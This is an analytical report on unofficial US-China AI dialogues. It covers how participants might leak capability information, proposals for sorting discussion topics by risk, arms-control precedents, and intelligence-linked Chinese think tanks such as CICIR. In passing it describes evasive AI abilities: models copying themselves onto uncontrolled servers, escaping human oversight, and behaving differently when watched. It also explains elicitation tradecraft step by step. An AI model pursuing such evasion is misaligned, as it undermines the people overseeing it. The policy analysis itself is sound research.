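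Beliefs about the future of AI can interest a rival as much as current abilities do. Hass said he found the Chinese members of the dialogue more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. In the Brookings webinar, Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, and Dong said that many Chinese companies concentrated on practical products, partly because they needed to make money quickly. Xiao said that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely on the question. These remarks would help an American analyst judge whether China is racing towards AGI, though a Chinese speaker might deliberately play down the country's ambitions.

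Shanahan, an American participant, has described something closer to a disclosure of capabilities. He said on NPR in September 2026 that Chinese participants had begun to admit, in his paraphrase, "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas". The remark revealed little, because Zhou Hongyi had already implied in public that China had no equivalent of Claude Mythos. It would have revealed much more if Shanahan had named the areas.

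Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, took part in several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people could discuss sensitive issues more candidly because they did not have to reach a consensus that would become public. She did not say what those issues were. The most candid meetings may therefore leave outsiders the least to examine. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that participants in his dialogue on economics, which includes AI, learn about the other side's red lines and how it makes decisions. Intelligence services also seek this information, but both sides share it deliberately in the dialogue.

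Before the Thailand meeting in 2024, Shanahan and the anonymous former official asked DefenseScoop to hold its story until the talks had ended, to "protect the process". They promised to say more once they had left Asia. They had already told the reporter the meeting's purpose, including plans for standards on testing military AI and for new work on chemical and biological weapons. The request shows that they worried about publicity during the talks, but it is not evidence that they were sharing secrets.

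The former official was especially pleased to have persuaded the Chinese side to move beyond broad principles and discuss the "nitty-gritty", such as how a country should investigate a fatal accident involving an AI weapon, and how others could trust that it had fixed the fault before using the weapon again. Such detail makes a dialogue more useful, but it also makes mistakes easier, because a participant explaining why a test matters may cite a real failure as an example.

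### Rules on secrets and evidence of leaks

Organisers' published rules mostly concern what participants may tell outsiders. Meserole explained that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams began in private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) describes an off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, that included industry experts and covered semiconductors and AI. Such a rule protects speakers from being quoted in the press but does not stop them from telling a foreign guest something secret.

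The ground rules Meserole listed did not include one on classified or company-confidential material. The hosts may give participants such a rule privately, or they may think it unnecessary. Former American officials remain legally bound to protect classified information, and company employees usually sign confidentiality agreements. These duties are clearest for documents and specific facts, and less clear on whether an employee may say that a line of research has been disappointing.

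None of these participants reports a case in which classified information or a company's technical secrets leaked through an AI dialogue. They and the press have described other disclosures, such as the Chinese participant's remark about a 75 per cent safety level and the request for Claude Mythos in Singapore. These revealed to outsiders what someone thought or wanted, but not how to build or attack an AI system.

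This is weak evidence that leaks are rare. Hosts choose what to publish and would remove any secret they noticed, so we should expect the publications to be harmless even if the conversations weren't. Participants are also vouching for themselves. Edelman and Shanahan have given years to these dialogues and want them to continue, and anyone who had accidentally revealed a secret would have good reason not to mention it. Even an honest participant can't know everything forty people said to one another over two days and several dinners.

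Successful elicitation would be even harder to detect. If it helped a Chinese laboratory avoid a dead end, the result would look like the laboratory's own good judgement. An American counterintelligence officer who traced the information to a dinner in Munich might well keep quiet, because disclosing the discovery could reveal how the officer made it.

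## Two proposals for choosing topics that do not leak

Organisers may never find out that a participant leaked something, so they can do most about leaks before the meeting, when they choose what to discuss. Two groups of researchers have tried to sort topics by how much discussing them could reveal. In May 2024 Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, listed subjects for Track II dialogues. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated four areas of research in which rival countries might work together.

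The two proposals largely agree that rules, institutions and shared standards are fairly safe subjects, while tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks or help make weapons are much more sensitive. Both also assume that participants will keep to the safe part of a topic, which gets harder as the conversation gets more useful.

### How a safety method can help a rival

Sharing safety research with a rival can benefit everyone by making the rival's AI safer, but many safety techniques also make an AI system more capable or useful, an effect called a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model much better at doing what any user wants, including an army. Guest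 and Williams use this example to show how a dialogue about safety could cause proliferation. They add that research into what happens inside a model, done for safety reasons, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

A rival could use the better AI against the country that shared the method, or to compete with it economically. Guest and Williams also worry about accidents. When the gap between two countries narrows, each may skip safety work to stay ahead, and the more developers of powerful AI there are, the more likely it is that one will be careless. So a dialogue could spread a good safety method and still make an accident more likely. Guest and Williams do not weigh that harm against the benefit, and call for more research.

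They do name three areas of technical safety research with low externalities. Multi-agent safety aims to prevent accidents when several AI systems interact, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010. Power aversion aims to stop systems from gathering money or influence that nobody told them to seek, and may make them less capable at some tasks. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour, for example when a system receives an input unlike anything in its training data. It works mainly as a safeguard, and false alarms can even slow a system down.

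These judgements depend on how developers build and use AI. If a company runs its AI agents in teams, a method that stops them from interfering with one another will also help the team finish its work, so multi-agent safety may have a larger externality than it appeared to in 2024. Guest and Williams also warn that if any of the three methods depends on details of a company's systems, describing it could reveal what those systems can do.

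### The 2024 list

Guest and Williams sort their topics under seven themes. The table gives examples of topics they consider lower-risk and the information they think would raise the risk. Red teaming, in the first row, means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | How to carry out risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming; company policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Which tests a particular company has started; details of how it audits its models |
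| National rules | Lessons from regulation, such as whether to have one AI regulator or several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased models; a government's intentions for AI |
| International rules | Risks that need joint action; new institutions; "red lines" that no developer should cross | Unpublished evidence about which abilities are likely to appear next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms on what researchers publish; bodies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | Details that would help someone get round a safeguard, such as how a company secures its model weights |
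| How AI could cause a catastrophe | Possible paths to accidents or misuse; recently published research | Problems seen in unreleased systems |
| Technical safety methods | Multi-agent safety, power aversion and anomaly detection | Methods that also make AI more useful |
| Testing models | How much access auditors need; tests of whether a model could escape human oversight | How to test for offensive abilities |

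For most of these entries, Guest and Williams consider a topic lower-risk if people can discuss it without sharing unpublished technical details or unpublished facts about what someone's AI can do. Their list therefore sorts information at least as much as topics. Participants could discuss almost anything if they kept to published facts, but could leak a secret under any of the seven headings if they didn't.

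The choice of topic matters most in the last row. Guest and Williams distinguish offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, which would help a model escape human oversight. To learn how dangerous a model could be, testers try to bring out the ability by varying the model's instructions or training it further. A good method of testing for offensive abilities is therefore partly a method of obtaining them. A government might also not want its rival to measure such abilities well, because poor measurements would make it harder for the rival to plan around them.

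Tests for evasive abilities seem safer to share, since a country would gain little from AI that escapes its control. Even so, Guest and Williams see some risk. METR, which tests how well AI models can act on their own, has studied whether the models could copy themselves and keep running without help. Anyone trying to build a more independent AI agent, for any purpose, could learn from such tests.

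### What a listener can infer from safety work

People can reveal a model's abilities without mentioning them. Guest and Williams warn that if a company says it has begun red teaming for a dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models could plausibly have it. A sudden increase in safeguards may suggest that the company's newest model is far more dangerous than the last. If several participants from one country insist that regulators should concentrate on AI-designed biological weapons, the others may suspect that AI has become better at designing them.

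A made-up example shows how much a listener could learn this way. Suppose an analyst believes that 20 out of 100 companies have a model that can break into well-defended networks. The analyst also believes that 90 per cent of those companies test for this ability, and that 30 per cent of the others test for it as a precaution. Then 18 companies with such a model run the test, and so do 24 without one. If the analyst hears that a company runs the test, they should raise the probability that it has such a model from 20 per cent to 18 out of 42, or about 43 per cent. If every company ran the test routinely, the probability would stay at 20 per cent.

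Companies could therefore reveal less by agreeing in public on a standard set of tests and running all of them on every major model. Departures from this routine, such as a new test that only one company uses, could still leak information. Guest and Williams note that there is no leak where outsiders could have seen a change for themselves, but some changes are hard to see. For example, Anthropic's safety policy at the time provided for tighter security around model weights and limits on what staff could know about certain systems once its models reached a higher level of danger. An employee who complained in passing about the new restrictions could reveal that the models had reached that level.

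The listener may also be wrong. A company might start a test because an executive read an alarming article, and a rival that hears about it might speed up its own programme in response to an ability that doesn't exist. Guest and Williams worry that such overestimates would leave the rival racing against an imaginary competitor. Track II dialogues could make this worse, since participants may hint at impressive secret projects that nobody present can check. The dialogues could also correct false impressions, which is one of the usual reasons for holding them. Guest and Williams suggest that a debrief afterwards might help participants notice distortions in their own impressions.

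### The 2025 ratings

Bucknall and colleagues consider all kinds of cooperation, from agreeing on a common goal to building software or testing a model together. Much of this gives a rival far more access than a conversation would, so their ratings don't translate directly to a dialogue. They point out that official guidance tells academics to check a partner's identity and possible military links, but rarely covers the risks of a particular technology. To fill that gap for AI safety, they consider four risks.

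One risk is that joint work advances AI everywhere, including capabilities that a participating country would rather nobody had. Another is that it helps a rival more than the country itself, which matters most to the country in the lead. Cooperation might also expose other strategic technology. For example, researchers estimating how much AI cyberattacks endanger a country's digital infrastructure might need to know in detail how that infrastructure works. And a partner might use the cooperation to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software the two sides build together.

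| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about AI | Minimal: mostly confirms claims and does not improve systems | Minimal: partners can restrict checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance |
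| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Minimal: writes down existing knowledge | Minimal: can keep to what all sides know | Minimal: can avoid subjects that touch on national security | Minimal: involves no direct work on AI systems, though states have used standards to favour themselves |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Minimal to moderate: useful for many purposes, including more capable AI | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use it, though partners might notice | Moderate: may require details of existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or tamper with software |
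| Evaluations: tests of abilities and safety | Minimal to moderate: small effect beside direct work on better AI | Minimal to moderate: good tests show how to get the most out of a model | Moderate: cyber and weapons tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testing may give a rival access to a model |

Verification does well because it starts from a claim that somebody has already made. If a developer declares which data it used to train a model, a verifier only has to check whether the declaration is true. But the methods used to check a claim could reveal more than that. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips may also see how its owners protect it. Some mathematical techniques for proving how a system behaves could uncover properties that its developers did not know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying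 outsiders to find flaws, so that backdoors are harder to hide.

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what everyone knows. Rivals could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a company should decide that a model is too dangerous to release. The paper also counts standards for protecting model weights as protocols, whereas Guest and Williams would keep the details of such protection out of a dialogue. The two positions are compatible if the partners discuss only general requirements. For example, an engineer can say that companies should limit who has access to the weights without revealing which controls failed at their own company last year.

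The risk with infrastructure depends on its type. Software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, probably reveals little, while a shared computing centre could help someone build dangerous AI. The greatest problem with evaluations is again that testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and that some developers later built the instruction into their products. A technique that short would be easy to pass on in conversation. They consider it much safer to work together on tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers.

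Organisers should read the low ratings with some care. No area scores above moderate on any risk, and the paper does not specify how much harm separates minimal from moderate. Several of the minimal ratings also assume that partners can avoid the sensitive part of the subject. For protocols, the paper says that partners could leave out matters of national security. A safe version of the topic therefore exists, but a real discussion may not stay within it.

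The four risks also don't quite cover unintended capabilities disclosure, since the third concerns strategic technology other than AI. An organiser who relied on the 2025 ratings alone could miss the easiest leak in a dialogue, a remark that reveals to a rival how advanced a company's AI is. It is better to use the two proposals together, the 2024 list as a guide to what people should say and the 2025 ratings as a guide to what they might later build.

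### Two precedents from arms control

Bucknall and colleagues cite two cases in which rivals deliberately shared something sensitive. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

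Few AI safety methods fit this precedent well. A lock on a bomb does not make the explosion larger, but reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more useful as well as safer. A closer match would be a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues say that a state could share such a method if it reduced the danger to everyone and revealed no commercial or military secrets. Another difference is that the American government decided what to share about the locks, whereas participants in an unofficial dialogue usually have to decide for themselves, sometimes mid-conversation.

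The Open Skies Treaty shows how states can limit what a rival learns. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. When President Eisenhower proposed such flights in 1955, Moscow rejected the idea as a cover for spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. States signed the treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002. By the end of 2019, members had made more than 1,500 flights.

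The treaty limits ground resolution to 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which does research for the US Congress. At those limits, the flights would yield basic information about military forces but not detailed technical intelligence. Members inspect and certify each aircraft's equipment in advance, and the country it flies over receives a copy of everything it records. Bucknall and colleagues see the agreed sensors as a model for AI verification, in which rivals would agree beforehand on what a check could reveal.

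Some American officials came to think Russia was learning too much anyway. In 2016 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress he was concerned that the flights helped another nation learn about critical infrastructure. Russia had just asked to use digital sensors, and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency testified that digital techniques gave it "incredible foundational intelligence" on that infrastructure, according to Brookings' *The case for open skies*. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty and said Russia appeared to be using the images to plan precision strikes (The Moscow Times, 2020). He also accused Russia of breaking the treaty by blocking flights over Kaliningrad. The United States left that November and Russia left a year later.

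It is unclear how much Russia gained. As the Arms Control Association notes, satellites can supply the same information in more detail, though not every member has them. But the dispute shows a weakness in any list of safe topics. Even if rules limit what each photograph can show, an analyst can learn more from hundreds of them than from any one, and better equipment can make permitted observations more valuable. Likewise, someone who attends ten rounds of a dialogue could piece together information that no single session revealed.

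A dialogue also has no equivalent of the treaty's inspections, because nobody can certify beforehand what a participant will say. Organisers could copy the rule on shared records by giving both sides the same written account of each session. Each side would then know roughly what it had told the other. The account might make participants speak less freely, and it would still miss conversations outside the sessions.

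### Rewriting an agenda item

Suppose the organisers of a dialogue propose the question "How do leading developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, and what have they learned?" Both countries have reason to discuss it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found moderate agreement about dangerous capabilities and the need to test for them. A Chinese standard mentions that people might use AI to write malicious software. American documents also raise the concern that the United States could inadvertently advance an adversary's cyber abilities, and discussing this question could have that effect.

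An engineer from an American company might answer that her team has dropped last year's exercises because they are no longer informative, and now tests the model on a copy of an industrial network with people defending it. She might add that the model gets twenty attempts and tools the team wrote for the purpose, and that the results should be ready by the autumn. She has given no scores and may feel that she has said nothing secret.

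A careful listener would conclude that the new model completes last year's exercises easily. The choice of a defended industrial network suggests that the company thinks its model might defeat one, which is a much more serious ability than defeating an undefended network. As Guest and Williams point out, some advice about testing is useful only to people whose AI has reached a certain level, so giving the advice reveals the level. The tools and the number of attempts give clues about how to get better results from any model, including a Chinese one. The autumn date may indicate when the company plans a release.

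If someone then asks whether the model has ever beaten the defenders, declining to answer gives away a little more. She answered everything else, so her refusal will look like a yes.

A safer version of the item would be "What should any developer have to show about a model's cyber abilities before releasing it, and who should check?" This moves the discussion from what one company does to what all companies should do. Participants could work from published results, such as the British government's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network, or from an invented model whose abilities the organisers describe in a handout. They would leave out the instructions, tools and pass marks used in any unpublished test.

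The organisers would also need a rule that everyone declines to discuss unreleased models, including professors who know nothing about them and companies with nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing. Circulating written papers a few weeks ahead would give employers a chance to remove anything sensitive. The organisers could also draw up the list of possible tests themselves, so that no participant gives something away by being the first to suggest one.

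Such a session could still lead the two sides to agree that every published result should state whether anyone was defending the network, how many attempts the model had and how much help the testers gave it. Each side would then be less likely to misread the other's announcements. But the engineer could not tell the group whether the published exercises still measure the most dangerous abilities her team sees, which may be what the others most need to know.

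### How well the proposals hold up

Guest and Williams acknowledge this drawback. They say that talks about international rules or safety risks might be more productive if participants could cite experiments on unreleased models. Their list excludes such evidence because of what it could reveal. Governments and companies often want to protect the information that would make a discussion worth having.

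The loss depends on the purpose. Without sharing secrets, two groups can agree on what a term means or learn how the other side would interpret a warning, but they are much less likely to settle which safeguards work on the newest models. Singer, who wants the two countries to compare their tests for dangerous abilities, called such discussions "delicate but doable" in July 2026. He would leave less sensitive subjects to Track II dialogues and take the rest to official talks, where governments can decide what to release.

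Many of the people behind the two proposals want such dialogues to happen. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the IDAIS meetings. Two of his co-authors are Singer, who runs dialogues for Carnegie, and Bengio, who attended the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Verification, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, was also among the main proposals from that meeting. The two projects are not fully independent of each other, since Guest and Williams thank Siddiqui for his advice and one of the 2025 authors works at their institute.

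None of this makes the reasoning wrong, and both groups explain it openly enough for a sceptic to check. It is more troubling that none of the 2025 paper's 22 authors lists an AI company, an intelligence service or a Chinese institution as an employer. Company engineers would know which harmless-sounding details reveal the most, and counterintelligence officers would know what intelligence collectors look for. Chinese experts, who have fewer public documents to quote, might rate the same topics differently.

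The 2024 list is also becoming outdated, since it predates Claude Mythos Preview and other models with strong hacking abilities. Some of its warnings about inference matter less now because everyone assumes that leading companies test for cyber abilities. The details of those tests matter more, since they may describe a working attack method.

Better hacking also makes offensive and evasive abilities harder to tell apart. Guest and Williams give self-copying, in which a model copies itself onto a server its developer does not control, as an example of an evasive ability. The model may first have to break into the server, so a detailed test of self-copying is partly a test of hacking. An up-to-date list should probably treat such tests as offensive, but it could keep tests that need no hacking, such as tests of whether a model behaves differently when it believes people are watching.

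The institute's summary page for Guest and Williams still lists the original topics. Later writers have mostly sorted topics in other ways instead of revising that list. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) separates technical from non-technical cooperation and treats risk management, red lines and lessons from running a safety institute as safer topics. It warns that even some of these could help Chinese AI advance, much as seatbelts and brakes let people drive faster. Siddiqui and colleagues look for topics the two countries already agree on, and find the strongest agreement on less dramatic problems such as unreliable systems.

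Agreement and safety from leaks do not always go together, and neither guarantees that it is the right time to discuss a topic. Guest and Williams consider red lines a lower-risk topic, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the official talks address them only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. It recommends starting with regular exchanges about how to assess and reduce the risks of AI models.

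Neither group reports testing its judgements against a real or simulated dialogue. A simulation would be fairly cheap. Organisers could give volunteers invented secrets about a fictional AI company, have them discuss topics from the list for a day, and ask experienced analysts to listen and try to work out the secrets. If the analysts did as well with the lower-risk topics as with the others, the list would give organisers a false sense of security.

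Even a list that passed this test would cover only what people say about the topics on the agenda. Guest and Williams set aside the risk of espionage against participants. Bucknall and colleagues consider deliberate harm, but mostly tampering with shared systems or misusing them, not recruiting the people who attend. A scientist who discusses only published research still meets everyone in the room, and some of them may work for institutes that report to an intelligence service.

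## CICIR and other dialogue partners tied to intelligence services

The best-known institute of this kind is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) in Beijing. It is a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) that also publishes journals, awards doctorates and receives foreign ambassadors. The director of one of its institutes is on the published list of Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Organisers can know from the start that CICIR's researchers work for an intelligence ministry, but they still have to judge how those researchers use a conversation.

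### A research bureau with a public name

CICIR is older than the MSS, the ministry it belongs to. *Redesigning state security* (Joske and Jeon, 2025) identifies its predecessor as a bureau of the Central Investigation Department, the Communist Party's foreign intelligence agency, that did research from publicly available sources in the mid-1960s. CICIR gives its founding date as 1980, when China's cabinet called for new institutes of international studies. In 1983 the leadership merged the department with the counter-intelligence arm of the police ministry to form the MSS, according to Greitens's *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (2025). By 2018 CICIR was the ministry's 11th bureau, the Research Bureau. The MSS then reorganised and renumbered its bureaus, and Joske and Jeon don't give CICIR's new number.

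It is less clear how closely the ministry directs CICIR's work. The Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit, compiled a detailed account from published material, *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). It cites David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, who wrote that the MSS paid most of CICIR's bills while its main customer was the party's top foreign policy body. Geng Huichang, who ran CICIR in the early 1990s, became minister of state security in 2007. But the Center found no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR, and it took some details from Hong Kong magazines that it considered sensationalist. The evidence that CICIR belongs to the ministry is strong, but it does not show which of the roughly 150 research fellows CICIR then employed were also trained intelligence officers.

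Much of the work of CICIR's researchers is explaining foreign countries to Chinese officials. Between June 2009 and December 2010, 53 per cent of the articles on foreign affairs in CICIR's main journal were about the United States. In 2020 its researchers wrote an internal report warning that hostility after the coronavirus outbreak could push relations with Washington into confrontation, according to *China's think tanks* (Lee, 2020). Researchers who do this work want to know what Americans think in private, and asking them is the simplest way to find out.

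### Visitors, fellowships and cyber talks

CICIR has had many opportunities to question foreign officials and policy experts. Its visitors in the winter and spring of 2010–11 included former US president Jimmy Carter, the US ambassador and a senior official from the Japanese foreign ministry's intelligence service, according to a list the Open Source Center took from CICIR's website. David Gompert, a former acting US director of national intelligence, discussed space and cyber security with CICIR's president. CICIR's researchers also spent time in Washington. Yuan Peng, then head of its American studies institute, had held fellowships at the Atlantic Council and Brookings.

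Some hosts described these contacts as purely academic. In August 2011 Vice President Biden met five Chinese think-tank experts at the US embassy in Beijing, and his schedule listed the meeting as a round-table with academics. One of the five was CICIR's president, Cui Liru, whom The Washington Times (2011) described as a longtime MSS officer working under cover.

CICIR's best-documented dialogue is on cyber security, with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Their joint statement, in Lawfare's *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, dates the first formal meeting to 2009, while CSIS (2011) gives 2010. Participants in this Track 1.5 dialogue discussed the use of force in cyberspace and worked through hypothetical attacks. They reached no agreement on limiting cyber espionage (Lemos, 2012, *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*).

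The tenth round took place in Beijing in January 2017, days before Donald Trump took office. An American participant described it in *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The Chinese side doubted that Washington had proved Russia's part in hacking the Democratic National Committee. Some Chinese participants also thought the American response was too late and too weak to deter anyone. At the dialogue and at a conference that week, people asked the American several times whether the new administration would continue official cyber talks. In the post, he wrote only that he thought it should.

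At a later round that November, the Americans asked how far articles by Chinese defence analysts about escalation in cyberspace reflected official thinking. According to *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017), the Chinese side replied that researchers should read only official documents. The Chinese military strategy paper they recommended gives no guidance on the subject. Such a reply reveals almost nothing, and few American academics would feel able to give one like it.

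CICIR's documented part in AI dialogues is much smaller. Its clearest link to a cross-border dialogue is the institute director on the Brookings–Tsinghua list, which does not show what this person said or reported. Li Yan, the director of CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security, has written about AI for China-US Focus. In January 2026, CICIR researchers joined a Tsinghua forum on AI and international security, which CISS (2026) described as bringing together experts from Chinese universities and institutes.

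CICIR also published an essay on relations with the United States on 13 May 2026, during the week of the Trump–Xi summit. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), the essay cited Claude Mythos as evidence that AI risks had become a global problem and warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It concluded that only China and the United States could lead the world towards rules that work. CICIR's researchers therefore write about the subjects of the AI dialogues and would have good reasons of their own to attend one.

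### Mattis's testimony

Peter Mattis, then a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, told a congressional commission on 9 June 2016 that such institutes mostly do "nothing more nefarious than open source collection and elicitation through interviews". He added that intelligence officers posing as academics had occasionally run secret agents (Mattis, 2016, *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*).

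Mattis also thought that open collection might be the strongest part of Chinese human intelligence. The internet has made foreign reports easy to obtain, so a visitor adds only unpublished information. Mattis divided this into gossip about a country's policy community, background information and, occasionally, something close to a direct intelligence report. He considered the gossip useful for targeting. A recruiter who hears that a visitor's colleague feels passed over for promotion, for example, knows whom to approach.

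Mattis said that Chinese writers define intelligence much as Western ones do. He quoted the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who defined it as the knowledge someone needs at a particular time to solve a specific problem. Mattis therefore rejected the popular idea that Chinese intelligence picks up scraps of information indiscriminately and sorts them out later. If he is right, a CICIR researcher probably arrives at a dialogue with a few particular questions and has little interest in most of what people say there.

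Those questions are more likely to be about policy than engineering. Mattis said that a bureaucracy outside the intelligence services handled most of China's collection of foreign science and technology. He also thought that the MSS had blind spots, because the foreigners it could most easily meet in China were China specialists. AI dialogues may help reduce one of these blind spots by introducing computer scientists and company staff to Chinese policy institutes that they would otherwise have little reason to visit.

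The ministry's interest in AI has probably also grown since then. Joske and Jeon think it created a bureau for research on data and AI within the past decade, partly to make use of the huge amounts of information it collects. They infer this from thin evidence, including a vaguely worded job advertisement.

Mattis gave no figure for "occasionally." He acknowledged that judging Chinese intelligence from outside meant speculating from a small share of its cases, and that the best operations might never become public. His distinction between ordinary collection and running agents is still useful because the two call for different precautions. A participant can guard against elicitation by deciding beforehand what not to discuss. That may not prevent recruitment, since an officer looking for an agent may want only a pleasant evening and an email address. Mattis had learned from interviews that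 Chinese services were willing to make an offer within one to three meetings.

### How a conversation becomes intelligence

In January 2017, Chinese participants asked whether the Trump administration would continue official cyber talks. Their question shows how intelligence could be gathered through a dialogue. Nothing suggests that they asked out of anything more than understandable curiosity, but Chinese leaders needed the answer, and an intelligence service would have sought it in much the same way.

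Intelligence collection starts with a decision. For example, Beijing could prepare proposals for official talks if they were going to continue, but would need another channel if they were not. Mattis notes that the minister of state security sits on the party's main policy groups, where he presumably learns what the leaders want to know. Officials then turn that need into questions specific enough for a person to answer, such as "Has anyone on the transition team mentioned the talks?" rather than "What is American cyber policy?"

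The next step is to work out who might know. A delegation list gives names and employers, and for Americans the MSS may have much more. Mattis told the commission that the files stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management covered millions of people with security clearances, along with their foreign contacts. He said the MSS could use those records to identify a person of interest as soon as they applied for a visa. Retired officials are attractive sources because they understand how decisions are made and still know the people making them.

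At the meeting, the researcher asks an easy question, such as "Should we keep a week free in the spring?", because a direct question about the transition team might put a former official on guard. A helpful American may take this as a scheduling question and reply that nobody has been appointed to run the talks yet, so summer is more realistic. The American has now revealed that the new team has neither dropped the talks nor staffed them. The next day, someone else could ask a second American about summer plans to see whether the answers match.

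That evening the researcher writes down what was said. A useful report records the words as closely as possible, identifies the speaker, explains how that person could have known, and separates the speaker's guesses from facts. Identifying the speaker conflicts with the Chatham House Rule. A think-tank memo can leave out the name with little loss, but an intelligence report is much less useful if the reader cannot tell whether a remark came from a former White House official or a graduate student. Anyone collecting information for an intelligence service therefore has a strong reason to break the Rule, and the speaker would almost never find out.

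Analysts then compare the report with others. Suppose they put the chance that the talks will continue at 40 per cent, and think an informed American is twice as likely to sound hopeful when the talks will continue as when they won't. One hopeful remark should raise their estimate to 57 per cent. Three hopeful remarks from people who formed their views separately should raise it to 84 per cent. If all three based their views on the same newspaper column, the estimate should stay at 57 per cent, so it matters how each speaker formed their view.

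A casual remark can also help an intelligence service check a secret source. A Hong Kong magazine claimed in 1996 that the MSS compared its secret reports with CICIR's open material before sending them to the Politburo, the party's top leadership. The Open Source Center considered the magazine sensationalist, so the claim deserves caution. But it fits Joske and Jeon's account, in which the MSS had a separate bureau before 2018 that probably evaluated and distributed reports from across the system. If reports were checked this way, an American's comment about summer scheduling could lead Beijing to trust or drop an agent unknown to the American.

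The finished assessment goes to the officials who needed it, and their reactions produce the next set of questions. For an AI dialogue, these might be whether Washington would really halt a risky training project, or which company's safety team the White House listens to. Such questions would sound natural in discussions of national rules and red lines. The lists of low-risk topics that Guest and Williams and others have drawn up offer little protection against them, because neither answer would help anyone build a model.

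### Partners whose ties are harder to see

CICIR is a relatively easy case because its affiliation is public. Alex Joske's *Spies and Lies*, a 2022 book on the ministry's covert operations, describes much less open organisations, including China Reform Forum, which presented itself as a think tank. Joske and Jeon list it among the fronts of a different MSS bureau, the 12th, which gathered foreign intelligence and tried to influence foreign elites.

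CICIR belonged to the ministry's research bureau, while China Reform Forum served a bureau that ran operations. The two could look much alike to a foreign guest, because both held the same kind of seminars and asked the same polite questions about American politics. Nothing in the Forum's name suggested that a guest might be talking to people whose main job was to cultivate foreigners. A unit inside a respectable institution could also serve as cover. Before 2018, according to Joske and Jeon, the ministry's bureau for research on Taiwan operated publicly as an institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

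Chinese military intelligence also has think tanks. Mattis named the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), along with CICIR, as an institute run by Chinese intelligence. According to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals*, CIISS has been the Chinese partner in a Track II cyber dialogue with the Harvard center, where General Hao Yeli and colleagues worked through a hypothetical third-party attack on critical infrastructure.

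A dialogue partner's connection to an intelligence service can go unnoticed by outsiders for decades. In October 2025 the security company Recorded Future concluded that BIETA, a Beijing institute, was almost certainly affiliated with the MSS. According to Thorne (2025), in *BIETA*, nobody had publicly examined the institute before, although it had existed since at least 1990 and its researchers had taken part in international academic conferences. Its research subjects include steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. Thorne based the conclusion on the careers of four staff members, links to a university that the MSS runs, and an address next to or inside the ministry's headquarters compound. A conference organiser checking a list of speakers would probably not have done this much research.

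### What American services learn from scientists

Western services also collect information through scientific contacts. During the Cold War, a CIA office interviewed Americans, including academics, when they returned from abroad. A Senate committee under Frank Church described the practice in 1976. The interviews were voluntary, and the officers generally said they worked for the CIA. A physicist returning from one of the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957, would have met people few American officials could reach. The general practice is not evidence of what any particular participant told the CIA.

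An interview of this kind is more respectable than elicitation because the traveller knows who is asking. The distinction matters little to the foreign colleague whose remarks are passed on, because that colleague never agreed to be an informant. This was true of Soviet scientists whose frank dinner conversation reached the CIA, and it is true of Americans whose frank remarks to a CICIR researcher reach the MSS.

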